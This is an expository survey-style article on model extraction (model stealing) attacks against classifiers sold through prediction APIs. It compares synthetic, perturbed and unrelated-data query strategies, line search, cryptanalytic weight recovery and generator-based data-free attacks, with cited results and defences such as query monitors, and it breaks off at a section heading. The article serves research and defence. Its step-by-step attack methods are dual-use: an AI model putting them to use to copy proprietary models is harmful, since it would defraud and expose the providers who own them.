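# Query strategies in model extraction attacks: synthetic, adversarial problem-domain and non-problem-domain queries

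## Model extraction and the three sources of queries

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack on a machine-learning model that outsiders can use but cannot inspect. The attacker sends the model inputs, records its outputs and trains a second model to reproduce them. Typically, a company has trained a classifier, keeps its parameters and training data private, and sells predictions through a web interface. The private classifier is called the target model and the copy is called the substitute model. Researchers have never agreed on these terms. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists close to twenty alternatives for the pair, including "victim", "oracle", "secret model", "knockoff" and "clone".

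*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists three reasons to want such a copy: to stop paying for predictions, to learn something about the private training data, and to find inputs that get past a spam or malware filter. At the time, Google charged at least $0.50 per thousand predictions, so a hundred thousand queries cost $50 or more. Providers can also cap the number of requests or watch for odd ones. The attacker therefore works within a query budget and mainly has to decide which inputs to send.

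The choice of queries hardly matters for very simple models. A logistic regression on *d* input features has *d* + 1 unknown parameters, and each answer that includes a probability gives one linear equation in them. Any *d* + 1 linearly independent inputs are therefore enough, even if the inputs are meaningless. Tramèr and colleagues recovered such models exactly with 41 queries on average. Deep networks usually can't be solved this easily, so the attacker has to learn the target's behaviour from examples, and what the substitute learns depends on where those examples lie in the input space.

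### The extraction loop

Most attacks that train a substitute follow the same cycle. Take a target that sorts photographs of traffic signs into 43 classes.

1. The attacker collects some first inputs, the seed samples. These might be a few dozen real photographs of signs, a few thousand unrelated pictures from the web, or grids of random pixels.
2. The attacker sends them to the target and stores each input with the answer.
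3. The attacker trains a substitute on all the pairs gathered so far.
4. With the help of the substitute, the attacker produces new inputs or picks them from a stock of unlabelled data.
5. The new inputs go to the target, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Strategies differ mostly at the first and fourth steps. The attacker owns the substitute and can run it on a million candidates and compute its gradients (how its output responds to small changes in each pixel) without querying the target. Some attacks don't use this advantage and instead prepare every input in advance, send one large batch and train once.

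Target models also differ in how much detail they return. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguished five levels: the predicted class alone, the class with its confidence score, the scores of the few likeliest classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw numbers from which the network computes those scores. Most experiments use either hard labels or soft labels. A hard label is the predicted class alone, such as "stop sign". A soft label is the full vector of probabilities, such as 0.71 for a stop sign, 0.22 for a yield sign and small remainders for the other classes, from which the attacker can see how close the second-likeliest class came.

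Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, ran the same attack with soft and hard labels and a budget of 10,000 queries. Compared with hard labels, soft labels raised the share of test images on which copy and target agreed from 72.71% to 86.90% for traffic signs, and from 64.20% to 77.29% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For handwritten digits, an easier task, agreement rose from 95.80% to 98.61%. For traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the gain was more than twice the gap between the best and worst query strategies at that budget. If one strategy receives soft labels and another hard labels, a comparison between them may therefore mostly measure the effect of the labels.

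### Measuring the copy

Four measures recur in the experiments, and they can disagree badly.

Test accuracy is the share of problem-domain test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly, where the problem domain is the kind of data the target was built for. Agreement compares the substitute with the target instead of with the truth. For a target *f*, a substitute *f̂* and a set of inputs *D*,

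$$\text{Agreement}(f,\hat f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=\hat f(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predicted classes match and 0 if they do not. When *D* is the problem-domain test set, this is agreement on test data. When *D* consists of inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space, it is agreement on uniform inputs, an estimate of how much of that space the copy gets right. Tramèr and colleagues reported both and called them "extraction accuracy", a name that is easy to confuse with accuracy proper.

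Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. To measure transferability, the attacker builds them on the substitute and counts how many also fool the target. Researchers count these differently. Oliynyk and colleagues started from inputs that both models classify correctly. In the ActiveThief experiments, Pal and colleagues measured the share of all perturbed test samples that the target misclassified, which can include samples it would have misclassified anyway.

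A toy case shows how much the four measures can differ. Let the inputs be points in a square, with coordinates *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, and let the target output "yes" whenever *a* exceeds 0.5. Real inputs fall in two small clusters, one around (0.1, 0.1), where the right output is "no", and one around (0.9, 0.9), where it is "yes". An attacker queries the target with real inputs and trains a substitute that outputs "yes" whenever *b* exceeds 0.5. Its test accuracy is 100%, and so is its agreement with the target on test data. On uniform inputs, agreement drops to 50%, so half of all random queries would have exposed the mistake, which real inputs could not reveal. Transferability is zero. For example, moving a point from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.6) changes the substitute's output but not the target's.

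Real networks show a milder form of the same thing. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing pictures (the Fashion-MNIST dataset) with the target's own training inputs and full knowledge of its training procedure, which is more than any attacker could hope for. The copies agreed with the target on about 93% of test images, 65% to 74% of adversarial examples, and 59% to 66% of uniformly random images. Even when a copy shared the target's random starting weights and the order of its training batches, agreement on test images reached only 93.7%, because small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic made the two networks diverge. A score of 60% on uniform inputs therefore doesn't show that an attack was poorly executed.

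A copy can also match the original model better on uniform inputs than on real data. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a decision tree for spam filtering, and their copy matched it on 100% of uniform inputs but on 87.20% of test emails. The attack distinguished the tree's branches by the confidence values they returned. Many branches of this tree returned identical values, so the attack missed some branches. Presumably the missing branches cover almost none of the input space but a fair amount of real email.

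Whether an attacker needs accuracy or fidelity depends on the goal. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) separates theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working product, so accuracy matters. Someone preparing a further attack on the target wants fidelity, meaning a copy that reproduces the target's predictions, including its errors. Suppose the target misreads one of ten traffic signs. A copy that misreads the same sign in the same way has 90% accuracy and 100% agreement with the target. A copy that reads all ten correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% agreement, which makes it better for theft but worse for planning an attack. A third copy that misreads only a different sign has the same 90% accuracy as the target but just 80% agreement with it.

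Functional equivalence, the strictest form of fidelity, means that the copy makes the same predictions as the original on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying some networks this exactly would require a number of queries exponential in the network's width. Attacks that train a substitute model aim for a less exact copy.

### Three classes of query

The division into synthetic, adversarial problem-domain and non-problem-domain queries comes from work on defence. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, proposed a monitor called VarDetect that tracks the stream of inputs from each customer, and they needed to say which streams should raise an alarm. They named three kinds of attacker data:

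- Synthetic (Syn): samples drawn from a multivariate uniform distribution, which for images means random pixels.
- Adversarially perturbed problem domain (AdvPD): a limited number of genuine problem-domain samples with noise added.
- Non-problem domain (NPD): natural data from elsewhere, for instance photographs crawled from the public web.

They contrasted these with two kinds of honest customer: those who send ordinary problem-domain data (PD) and those who send alternative problem-domain data (AltPD), which is similar but belongs to classes absent from the target's training data, such as other types of traffic sign. They then sorted twelve published attacks into the three attacker classes.

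| Class | Attacks | How the attacker gets the next inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Syn | Uniform retraining; line-search retraining | Random draws, or a search for points where the target's answer changes |
| AdvPD | JSMA; N FGSM; N I-FGSM; T-RND FGSM; T-RND I-FGSM | Altering genuine samples along the substitute's gradients |
| NPD | Random; uncertainty; k-center; DFAL; DFAL + k-center | Picking from a pool of unrelated natural images |

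Both synthetic attacks come from Tramèr and colleagues. Their third attack, adaptive retraining, is missing from the list because no implementation for neural networks was available. Pal and colleagues use the label JSMA for a 2017 method by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, which the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues lists as Jacobian-based data augmentation. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that most changes the classifier's loss. The prefix N means that the shift leads away from the current class, T-RND means that it leads towards a randomly chosen class, and I means that the attacker repeats it in small steps. The five NPD entries all come from ActiveThief and differ only in the rule for picking images.

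The line-search attack fits the definition poorly because its inputs come from a search rather than a uniform distribution. The Syn class makes more sense if it covers any input that is not based on a natural sample.

A more serious gap is that the scheme has no class for attackers who hold plenty of unaltered problem-domain data. It assumes that attackers have little or none, so a monitor built on it would mistake those with plenty for honest customers. Yet Jagielski and colleagues studied such an attacker, who had the target's training images without their labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 250 queries were enough to produce a substitute with 95.82% accuracy, compared with 97.36% for the target. The attacker also trained the substitute on thousands of images that were never sent to the target. So the three classes cover only extraction attacks where problem-domain data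 is scarce.

In the ActiveThief paper a year earlier, Pal and much the same group of colleagues used the terms synthetic non-problem-domain data (SNPD), natural non-problem-domain data (NNPD) and limited problem-domain data (PD). SNPD corresponds to Syn and NNPD to NPD. The earlier PD label covered the data behind Papernot's attack, which the 2021 paper classifies as AdvPD. PD therefore refers to an attacker's data in the 2020 paper but to an honest customer's queries in the 2021 paper. The 2020 paper also counted random noise as a kind of non-problem-domain data, which the 2021 paper does not.

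Surveys classify queries differently. Oliynyk and colleagues used four categories: the target's original training data, problem-domain data, non-problem-domain data and artificial data. They treated perturbed samples as one technique for reducing the number of queries, not as a separate category. The more recent *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided data-driven attacks into problem-domain, non-problem-domain and data-free attacks, and discussed adversarial examples separately, as a way to optimise queries. It also listed ActiveThief under both problem-domain and non-problem-domain attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, where the attacker queried the target with non-problem-domain samples only. Results reported for "problem-domain attacks" may therefore cover different sets of methods in different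 papers.

### Making inputs and choosing them

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing where an input comes from with how the attacker decides to send it. Synthesis means computing a new input. Pool selection means ranking existing samples with a procedure called the selection rule and sending the best ones unchanged.

The DFAL rule in the table shows why the two need separating. It applies DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for a small change that makes the substitute misclassify an image. An AdvPD attacker would send the changed image to the target. DFAL only measures the size of the change, then sends the clean originals that needed the smallest changes, which are presumed to lie closest to the substitute's decision boundary, where its predicted class switches. The provider therefore sees altered traffic signs in the first attack and ordinary photographs in the second, even though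 both use closely related calculations, one to synthesize queries and the other to select them.

Selecting queries from a pool ensures that every query is a natural image, but the attacker can do no better than the best query in the pool. Synthesis can in principle reach any point in the input space, including vast regions where real inputs never fall and a correct copy is of little use to the attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack that combines the two by first generating artificial images and then using an evolutionary algorithm to pick those the target classifies with high confidence. Selection from a pool can also be random, as in the "random" attack in the NPD row.

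### Cases at the borders

AdvPD is better read as requiring gradients from the substitute model. The 2021 definition, noise added to a few problem-domain samples, is worded broadly enough to include an attacker who turns fifty real photographs of traffic signs into thousands by randomly shifting their colours. But all five attacks filed under AdvPD use the substitute's gradients, while colour shifts use no feedback from the substitute and could all be prepared before the first query. Pal and colleagues made this distinction elsewhere in the same paper. They needed examples of abnormal inputs to train their monitor, and they blended problem-domain samples with random noise partly to avoid imitating the AdvPD attacker. On the narrower reading, random colour shifts are plain augmentation of problem-domain data, and they make a useful baseline for testing whether the gradients contribute anything.

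Images of the same kind as the training data but from unseen classes are harder to label as problem-domain or non-problem-domain (NPD). Pal and colleagues built their AltPD customer by holding out half of a dataset's classes and training the target on the rest. They treated this customer as honest, though an attacker could send the same images. The ActiveThief paper uses a looser definition, counting medical images as problem-domain data for a model trained on medical images. By that definition, unfamiliar traffic signs would also be problem-domain data for a model trained on traffic signs. Oliynyk and colleagues borrowed a stricter definition from research on transfer learning, in which a domain consists of a feature space and a probability distribution over it. Under this definition, unfamiliar signs and photographs of furniture both share the target's feature space but differ in distribution,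 the signs much less than the furniture. Distance from the problem domain is a matter of degree, and the label NPD does not show how far a given pool is from the target's task. ImageNet, the large photograph collection usually used as the pool, is far from handwritten digits but contains many dogs, cats and trucks, which are all classes in CIFAR-10.

Images from a trained generator fall outside the literal 2021 definition of Syn, which mentions only uniform sampling. They fit the broader class of inputs not derived from natural samples if the generator was trained without natural data. The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues describes generators that start without such data and learn to produce images on which the substitute and the target disagree. Other generators are first trained on a small set of problem-domain samples. The ActiveThief paper describes one such attack as reliant on problem-domain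 data, even though every image it sends is artificial. For these attacks, it is useful to record the generator's training data, since an attacker without access to such samples could not have run the attack.

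## Synthetic queries from uniform sampling and line search

Logistic regression, where almost any *d* + 1 queries are enough, is the simplest case in which random inputs work. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the sum *z* into a probability *p* with the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). That function has an inverse, so an attacker who receives *p* can work back to the sum, which is linear in the unknown weights and constant:

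$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta$$

Suppose a target has two features, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and outputs the probability of "yes". Its secret weights are 2 and −1, and its constant is 0.6. The attacker sends three corners of the square:

| Query (*a*, *b*) | Answer *p* | ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.646 | 0.60 | β = 0.60 |
| (1, 0) | 0.931 | 2.60 | *w*₁ + β = 2.60 |
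| (0, 1) | 0.401 | −0.40 | *w*₂ + β = −0.40 |

Subtraction gives *w*₁ = 2.00 and *w*₂ = −1.00, which completes the attack. Almost any other three points would have worked, the exception being three points on one line, where one equation follows from the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues never needed more than 113 queries to extract a two-class logistic regression, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner trained on. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch because none of them depends on an earlier answer.

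Rounding the probabilities is a weak defence. If the target above rounds its answers to two decimals, the attacker gets weights of 1.97 and −1.02 and a constant of 0.62, which is still a good copy. When Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals did not weaken the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals did, but the attack still performed far better than their best attack with hard labels.

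With more than two classes the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker solves them by training a copy in the usual way until its probabilities match the answers. For multiclass regression this works about as well as before. For one such model with five classes and 530 parameters, 530 queries gave a perfect copy. Half as many gave 99.96% agreement on test data, because each answer contains several probabilities and so provides several equations.

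Neural networks are harder to extract because training can settle on a solution that doesn't fit the target's answers exactly. For networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units, Tramèr and colleagues needed 5,410 queries on average, or five per parameter, to get above 99.9% agreement. With ten times as many queries, the copies matched the targets on every input tested.

### Finding a boundary by halving

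With hard labels, the same three queries return "yes", "yes" and "no". The attacker learns only that β is positive, that *w*₁ + β is positive and that *w*₂ + β is negative. Infinitely many models satisfy those conditions. Even unlimited queries could not determine the target's exact weights and constant, because a model with weights 4 and −2 and a constant of 1.2 gives the same labels as the target on every input. The attacker can recover at most the decision boundary, which here is the line *b* = 2*a* + 0.6.

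Random queries recover the line slowly. The "no" region is a triangle in one corner that covers 4% of the square, so about 96 of every 100 random queries return "yes", and most of those are too far from the line to help much in locating it.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published a better method in 2005, in a study of how spammers might evade filters. It applies to any two-class linear classifier and rests on line search, which works like this on the example:

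1. Find two inputs with different labels. Here (0, 0) is "yes" and (0, 1) is "no", so the boundary crosses the segment between them.
2. Query the midpoint, (0, 0.5). The answer is "yes", so the crossing lies between 0.5 and 1.
3. Query the midpoint of what remains, (0, 0.75). The answer is "no", so the crossing lies between 0.5 and 0.75.
4. Keep halving. The next two answers narrow the range to between 0.5625 and 0.625.

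Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the crossing, at 0.6, to within 1/1024 of the segment's length. Random sampling along the same segment would take about 2,000 queries, on average, to reach the same precision. A second search, from (0, 1) to (1, 1), finds another crossing at (0.2, 1), and the two points determine the line. The total is 23 queries, including the three corners, compared with three when the target returned probabilities.

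With *d* features, the boundary is a flat surface determined by *d* points, so the number of queries needed grows with *d*. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the Lowd–Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as the equation-solving attack.

It also fails when there are more than two classes. It extends to some curved boundaries, but only if the attacker can compute a transformation of the inputs that makes the boundary flat. The attacker must also be able to vary the inputs smoothly. For example, if a service asks for marital status as a category and converts it to numbers internally, the attacker cannot query a point halfway between "married" and "divorced".

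Halving also works with soft labels. To trace the branches of decision trees, Tramèr and colleagues varied one feature at a time and halved its range until they found the threshold where the tree's confidence value changed. On BigML, a commercial prediction service, they needed 1,150 queries to recover a credit-risk tree and 4,013 to recover a tree trained on a survey about steak. They used similar searches on Amazon's service to find the hidden bins it sorted numeric features into before applying its model.

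### Three ways to retrain

For targets beyond the reach of Lowd and Meek, Tramèr and colleagues gave up on solving for the parameters directly. They trained a substitute on labelled queries and hoped that a good fit to those queries would carry over to the rest of the input space. They compared three ways to spend a budget of *m* queries:

- **Uniform retraining** draws all *m* points at random from the input space, sends them and trains once.
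- **Line-search retraining** uses halving to find points near the target's decision boundaries, then trains on everything it queried along the way.
- **Adaptive retraining** splits the budget into rounds. It starts with random points, trains a substitute, picks new points where that substitute is least certain, queries them and retrains. The idea comes from active learning, the study of how a learner should choose its own examples.

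Line search and adaptive retraining look for different boundaries. Line search looks for the target's boundary and queries the target at every halving, so at ten queries per crossing, 1,000 queries yield about 100 boundary points. The early queries in each search also land far from the boundary. Adaptive retraining looks for the substitute's boundary, which the attacker can do without querying the target, and then queries the target once for each point it finds. Those points lie near the target's boundary only if the substitute is already roughly right.

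A later paper, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), blurs this distinction. It proposes a detector for extraction attacks and some new attacks, and uses line-search retraining as a baseline under the name TRAMER. *PRADA* describes this baseline as a search for points closest to the boundary of the current substitute, whereas Tramèr and colleagues describe queries that search for the boundaries of the target. The difference may be only one of wording, since *PRADA* points to the original published code, but anyone who rebuilt the attack from the *PRADA* description would get a different attack that needs a different number of target queries per point.

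### Results by type of model

The value of boundary-seeking depends heavily on the target. The table gives average query counts from the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues.

| Target | Soft labels | Hard labels | Effect of seeking boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries, 100% agreement | 827 queries, over 99% (adaptive) | Line search and adaptive both beat uniform |
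| Multiclass regression | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% | Adaptive helps; line search does not |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, about 99% | Little gain from either |
| Support vector machine with a curved (RBF) boundary | Not available | 2,050 queries, over 99% | Adaptive does best |

On two-class linear models, adaptive retraining was the best of the three strategies, and at small query budgets it outperformed the Lowd–Meek attack. Once the budget allowed a line search along every feature, Lowd–Meek was clearly better. This makes sense because the attack exploits the boundary's flatness, so a few precise points determine all of it and further points add only precision.

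In multiclass regression, the boundary between any two classes is still flat, but line search did no better than random queries. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the searches had to be divided among too many boundaries. This is plausible because a ten-class model has up to 45 pairs of classes, so the 100 boundary points from a budget of 1,000 queries come to about two per pair. One of their models had ten classes and 64 features, and two points provide very little information about a flat surface in 64 dimensions. Adaptive retraining finds more boundary points with the same number of queries and remained the best strategy.

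For these multiclass models, the copies produced by all three strategies agreed with the target more often on test data than on uniform inputs. Tramèr and colleagues take this to mean that real data mostly lay far from the boundaries. If so, a slightly misplaced boundary changes few of the copy's predictions on real inputs, and locating boundaries precisely helps an attacker less than the effort of line search would suggest.

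On neural networks, neither line search nor adaptive retraining gave much benefit over uniform sampling at the budgets tested. A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so locating one point on it accurately gives little information about where the rest lies. With 108,200 queries on average, or 100 per parameter, the substitutes agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of uniform inputs. The paper prints these two figures under its symbols for error, but they must be accuracies, because its introduction reports matches of over 99% for neural networks.

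Random querying with hard labels therefore worked well on neural networks, though it took roughly twenty times as many queries as the soft-label attack. But the networks were tiny, with at most 2,225 parameters, and the datasets behind the averages included points in a plane and the four measurements of the Iris flower data. A hundred thousand random points densely cover a space of two or four dimensions but come nowhere near covering the space of images.

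### Why noise fails on image classifiers

An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and an attacker who draws each pixel at random gets noise. Pal and colleagues used such noise as a baseline in the ActiveThief experiments. They sent 100,000 noise inputs to each of six targets and measured agreement on real test data. For the text models, the noise consisted of randomly drawn words.

| Target | Task | Agreement after 100,000 noise queries |
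|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 20.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10.62% |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs, 43 classes | 45.53% |
| MR | Film-review sentences, 2 classes | 75.79% |
| IMDB | Full film reviews, 2 classes | 53.23% |
| AG News | News items, 4 classes | 35.50% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on IMDB, so the attack extracted almost nothing on those two tasks. Querying with a tenth as many natural photographs, chosen at random, gave 91.64% on MNIST and 63.75% on CIFAR-10.

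Pal and colleagues explain that the target rarely predicts many of its classes when it receives noise, so the substitute never learns to recognise them. For example, if a digit classifier almost never labels noise as "seven", the attacker gets almost no training examples for that class.

In high dimensions, uniformly sampled images are likely to receive only a few of a classifier's labels. They differ in every pixel, but they are nearly identical in the respects that matter to a classifier. The average brightness of 784 random pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, almost always falls between 0.47 and 0.53, whereas a typical handwritten digit is mostly black. The chance that a random image has 600 or more pixels below a tenth of full brightness is less than one in 10^400, so more queries won't help. Line search has the same problem because it must start from two inputs with different labels. If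 the classifier labels every noise image a "three" or an "eight", the attacker can search only for the boundary between those two classes, and only in the part of the input space that contains noise.

Text may partly avoid this problem because single words carry meaning. A random string of words can include "dull" or "wonderful", which a sentiment classifier may treat much as it would in a real sentence. That could explain the 75.79% on short film-review sentences. Full reviews may have done much worse because the positive and negative words in a longer random text cancel out.

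Juuti and colleagues got even lower scores with line-search retraining on images, even though their attacker received soft labels. The attack used a quarter of its queries on random points and the rest on line searches. Test agreement was 6.3% on MNIST after 102,400 queries and 0.2% on traffic signs after 110,880. On MNIST, they also compared several attacks by their agreement with the target on random inputs, and this attack scored highest. The copy had learned how the target responds to random noise, which is of little use for recognizing digits.

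The MNIST copy was also of little use for planning further attacks. Juuti and colleagues used it to build adversarial examples meant to make the target predict a chosen wrong digit. Of these, 1.1% worked, compared with 1.0% of random changes of the same size.

The 6.3% and the 20.56% that Pal and colleagues found for MNIST could describe almost equally bad copies, because the two papers used different metrics. Pal and colleagues counted matching predictions. Juuti and colleagues used a macro-averaged F-score, which rates the copy on each class separately, penalises both missed examples and false alarms, and then averages over the classes. For example, a copy might label every three and eight correctly and divide all other digits evenly between those two labels. If all digits are equally common, this copy agrees with the target on 20% of images, but its macro-averaged F-score is only 6.7%.

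The same explanation does not work for traffic signs. A copy that gave the same answer for every sign would get a macro-averaged F-score close to 0.2%, but one that matches the target on 45.53% of signs has clearly learned to tell some of them apart. The two papers used different target networks and training procedures, and three quarters of the TRAMER budget went to line searches rather than plain noise. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A score for "random queries" from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for an attack in another.

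A shortage of equations doesn't fully explain the failure. The smallest network that Juuti and colleagues attacked, the one for MNIST, had 486,011 parameters. Each soft label contains nine independent numbers, so 102,400 queries returned more than 900,000 numbers, nearly twice the number of unknowns. But nearly identical inputs produce largely redundant equations, and a training procedure that stops at an approximate fit can satisfy them without getting the rest of the network right. At 100 queries per parameter, the rate that worked for small networks with hard labels, extracting this network would take 48.6 million queries and cost about $24,000 at Google's 2016 price. This estimate assumes that the rate holds for much larger networks and inputs, which the noise results give no reason to expect.

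### Boundary search for exact parameters

Cryptographers have since used synthetic queries to recover a target's weights without training a substitute. They use searches to measure the target's geometry and compute the weights from the measurements, much as in the logistic regression example. The resulting copy is exact or close to it, so it doesn't matter that the queries look nothing like real data.

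The method depends on the ReLU, a common building block that passes on a neuron's weighted sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is linear except where some neuron switches on or off. For example, suppose a one-neuron network outputs 1 + 3·max(0, *x* − 0.4). Queries at 0.1 and 0.2 both return 1, so the output there is flat. Queries at 0.8 and 0.9 return 2.2 and 2.5, so the output there rises with slope 3. The lines through these two pairs of points meet at *x* = 0.4, the exact point where the neuron switches.

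*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) applied this to whole networks. The attacker searches along lines through the input space for such kinks. At each kink, the attacker uses how the slope changes in different directions to work out the weights going into the neuron that switched. After recovering one layer, the attacker can compute and remove its effect, then start on the next. With about three million queries, the attack extracted a digit classifier with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25 on any input. That is about 30 queries per parameter, fewer than the 100 per parameter that Tramèr and colleagues used for approximate copies with hard labels.

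However, the attack needs the network's raw numerical output and 64-bit precision, and the attacker must know the architecture and be free to send any input. A kink also shows where a neuron switches but not which side is active, so the 2020 attack had to try combinations of sides, whose number doubles with every neuron. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoided this search. The output tends to change faster on the active side, so they could identify that side with enough measurements. They applied their method to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

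Hard labels hide the kinks, because a neuron can switch while the answer stays "dog". *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first to get around this in theory, but its method took exponential time. Its abstract mentions a network with 10^5 parameters, while Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, write that it never handled more than four hidden neurons. Both can be true if nearly all of the parameters were weights on a very long input, so parameter counts alone are a poor guide to how hard a network is to extract.

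Carlini and colleagues' own attack in the 2024 paper starts from the halving procedure of 2005 and adds several steps:

1. Find a point on the decision boundary by halving the segment between two inputs with different labels.
2. Step away in a random direction and find a second boundary point nearby.
3. Follow the boundary from one point through the other. It runs straight until some neuron switches, and there it bends.
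4. Measure the tilt of the boundary on both sides of the bend. To do this, move slightly along one input feature, then search along another for the way back to the boundary. The ratio of the two distances gives the tilt in that pair of directions. Repeat for every feature.
5. Compute the edge where the two flat pieces meet. The edge lies in the surface on which the neuron switches.

One edge does not determine the surface, because the surface could still rotate around it. A second edge from the same neuron fixes the surface, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. The scale doesn't matter, because the attacker can compensate for it in the next layer. To find the sign, the attacker follows the boundary away from the bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later neuron. This distance is usually shorter on the side where the original neuron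 is active.

The paper reports the extraction of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, which would be a large advance on four neurons. However, according to Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the sign-recovery test on the trained network was white-box. The program used the target's own weights to compute the tilt of the boundary and its internal state to detect when a neuron switched. An attacker has access to neither. The test is good evidence that the geometry contains the necessary information, but much weaker evidence that someone with only labels could measure it accurately enough. Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that used only labels, but on an untrained network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and weights specially constructed to make the signs easier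 to find.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) also raises a theoretical objection to the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. A neuron produces a bend only if the attacker can find inputs that switch it. In deeper layers of trained networks, Ito et al. found neurons that stay active for almost every input, and the number of queries needed to switch some of them grew exponentially with depth. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but one that is always on affects every later layer, and the attack cannot continue correctly without its weights. Ito et al. propose inferring its combined effect from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. The resulting copy is accurate as long as the rarely switching neurons stay in their usual state.

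The 2026 paper by Ito and colleagues is the first to demonstrate the whole label-only attack on trained deep networks. The attack finds the signs from tilts that the attacker has already measured, so that step needs no extra queries. The targets classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were off at least 99% of the time, and the copies agreed with the targets on 98.477% to 100% of random inputs.

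Those inputs were Gaussian noise, as were the inputs used to decide which neurons counted as almost always off. Real images might activate a neuron that noise rarely activates, so agreement on digit images could be somewhat lower than these figures.

Cost is the more serious limit. Ito and colleagues used about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each with six. Nearly all of these queries went into finding bends and measuring tilts, at roughly 265,000 queries per bend. At Google's 2016 price, the queries would cost about $2.7 million per four-layer network and $53 million per six-layer network, for networks with around 14,000 parameters.

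In practice, all of these attacks have been limited to fully connected ReLU networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their approach would fail on an activation function without straight pieces, such as the sigmoid. The hard-label attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send arbitrary real numbers with high precision. An ordinary image service doesn't allow such precision because its pixels have only 256 brightness levels. After eight halvings between two images, no pixel can move more than about one level, which is far too coarse to measure the tilt of the decision boundary. The MNIST classifier on which line-search retraining failed in the PRADA experiments was also about 35 times the size of the largest trained network extracted this way from labels alone.

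## Synthetic queries from trained generators

Random pixels fail as queries to most image classifiers because the target assigns them only a few of its labels. In 2020, several groups replaced random pixels with images from a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The attacker trains the generator during the attack, so its images change as the target returns outputs. These attacks are usually called data-free because the attacker starts without any images.

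### Generator against substitute

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, built an attack known as DFME. It works like this:

1. The attacker draws a vector *z* of random numbers from a normal distribution and feeds it to the generator *G*, which outputs an image.
2. The image goes to both the target *f* and the substitute *f̂*.
3. The attacker computes a loss, which measures how far apart the two outputs are.
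4. The attacker adjusts the substitute's weights to reduce the loss.
5. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to increase it.

The substitute and the generator therefore pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(G(z)),\,\hat f(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

The generator is rewarded for producing images that the substitute still gets wrong, so it has to find new ones once the substitute has learned those. The objective does not reward realism, and the images that Truong and colleagues show from late in an attack on CIFAR-10 look nothing like the dataset's photographs.

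The choice of loss strongly affects the copy's accuracy. Truong and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the target's and the copy's logits, the raw numbers behind the class probabilities. The target returns only probabilities, so the attacker takes their logarithms and subtracts the mean. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give logits of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. This works because the true logits of the networks they checked average almost exactly zero. The copy reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this loss, compared with 76.7% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Truong and colleagues attribute the gap to the divergence's gradients, which shrink towards zero as the copy approaches the target and leave the generator with little to learn from.

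### Estimating the target's gradient

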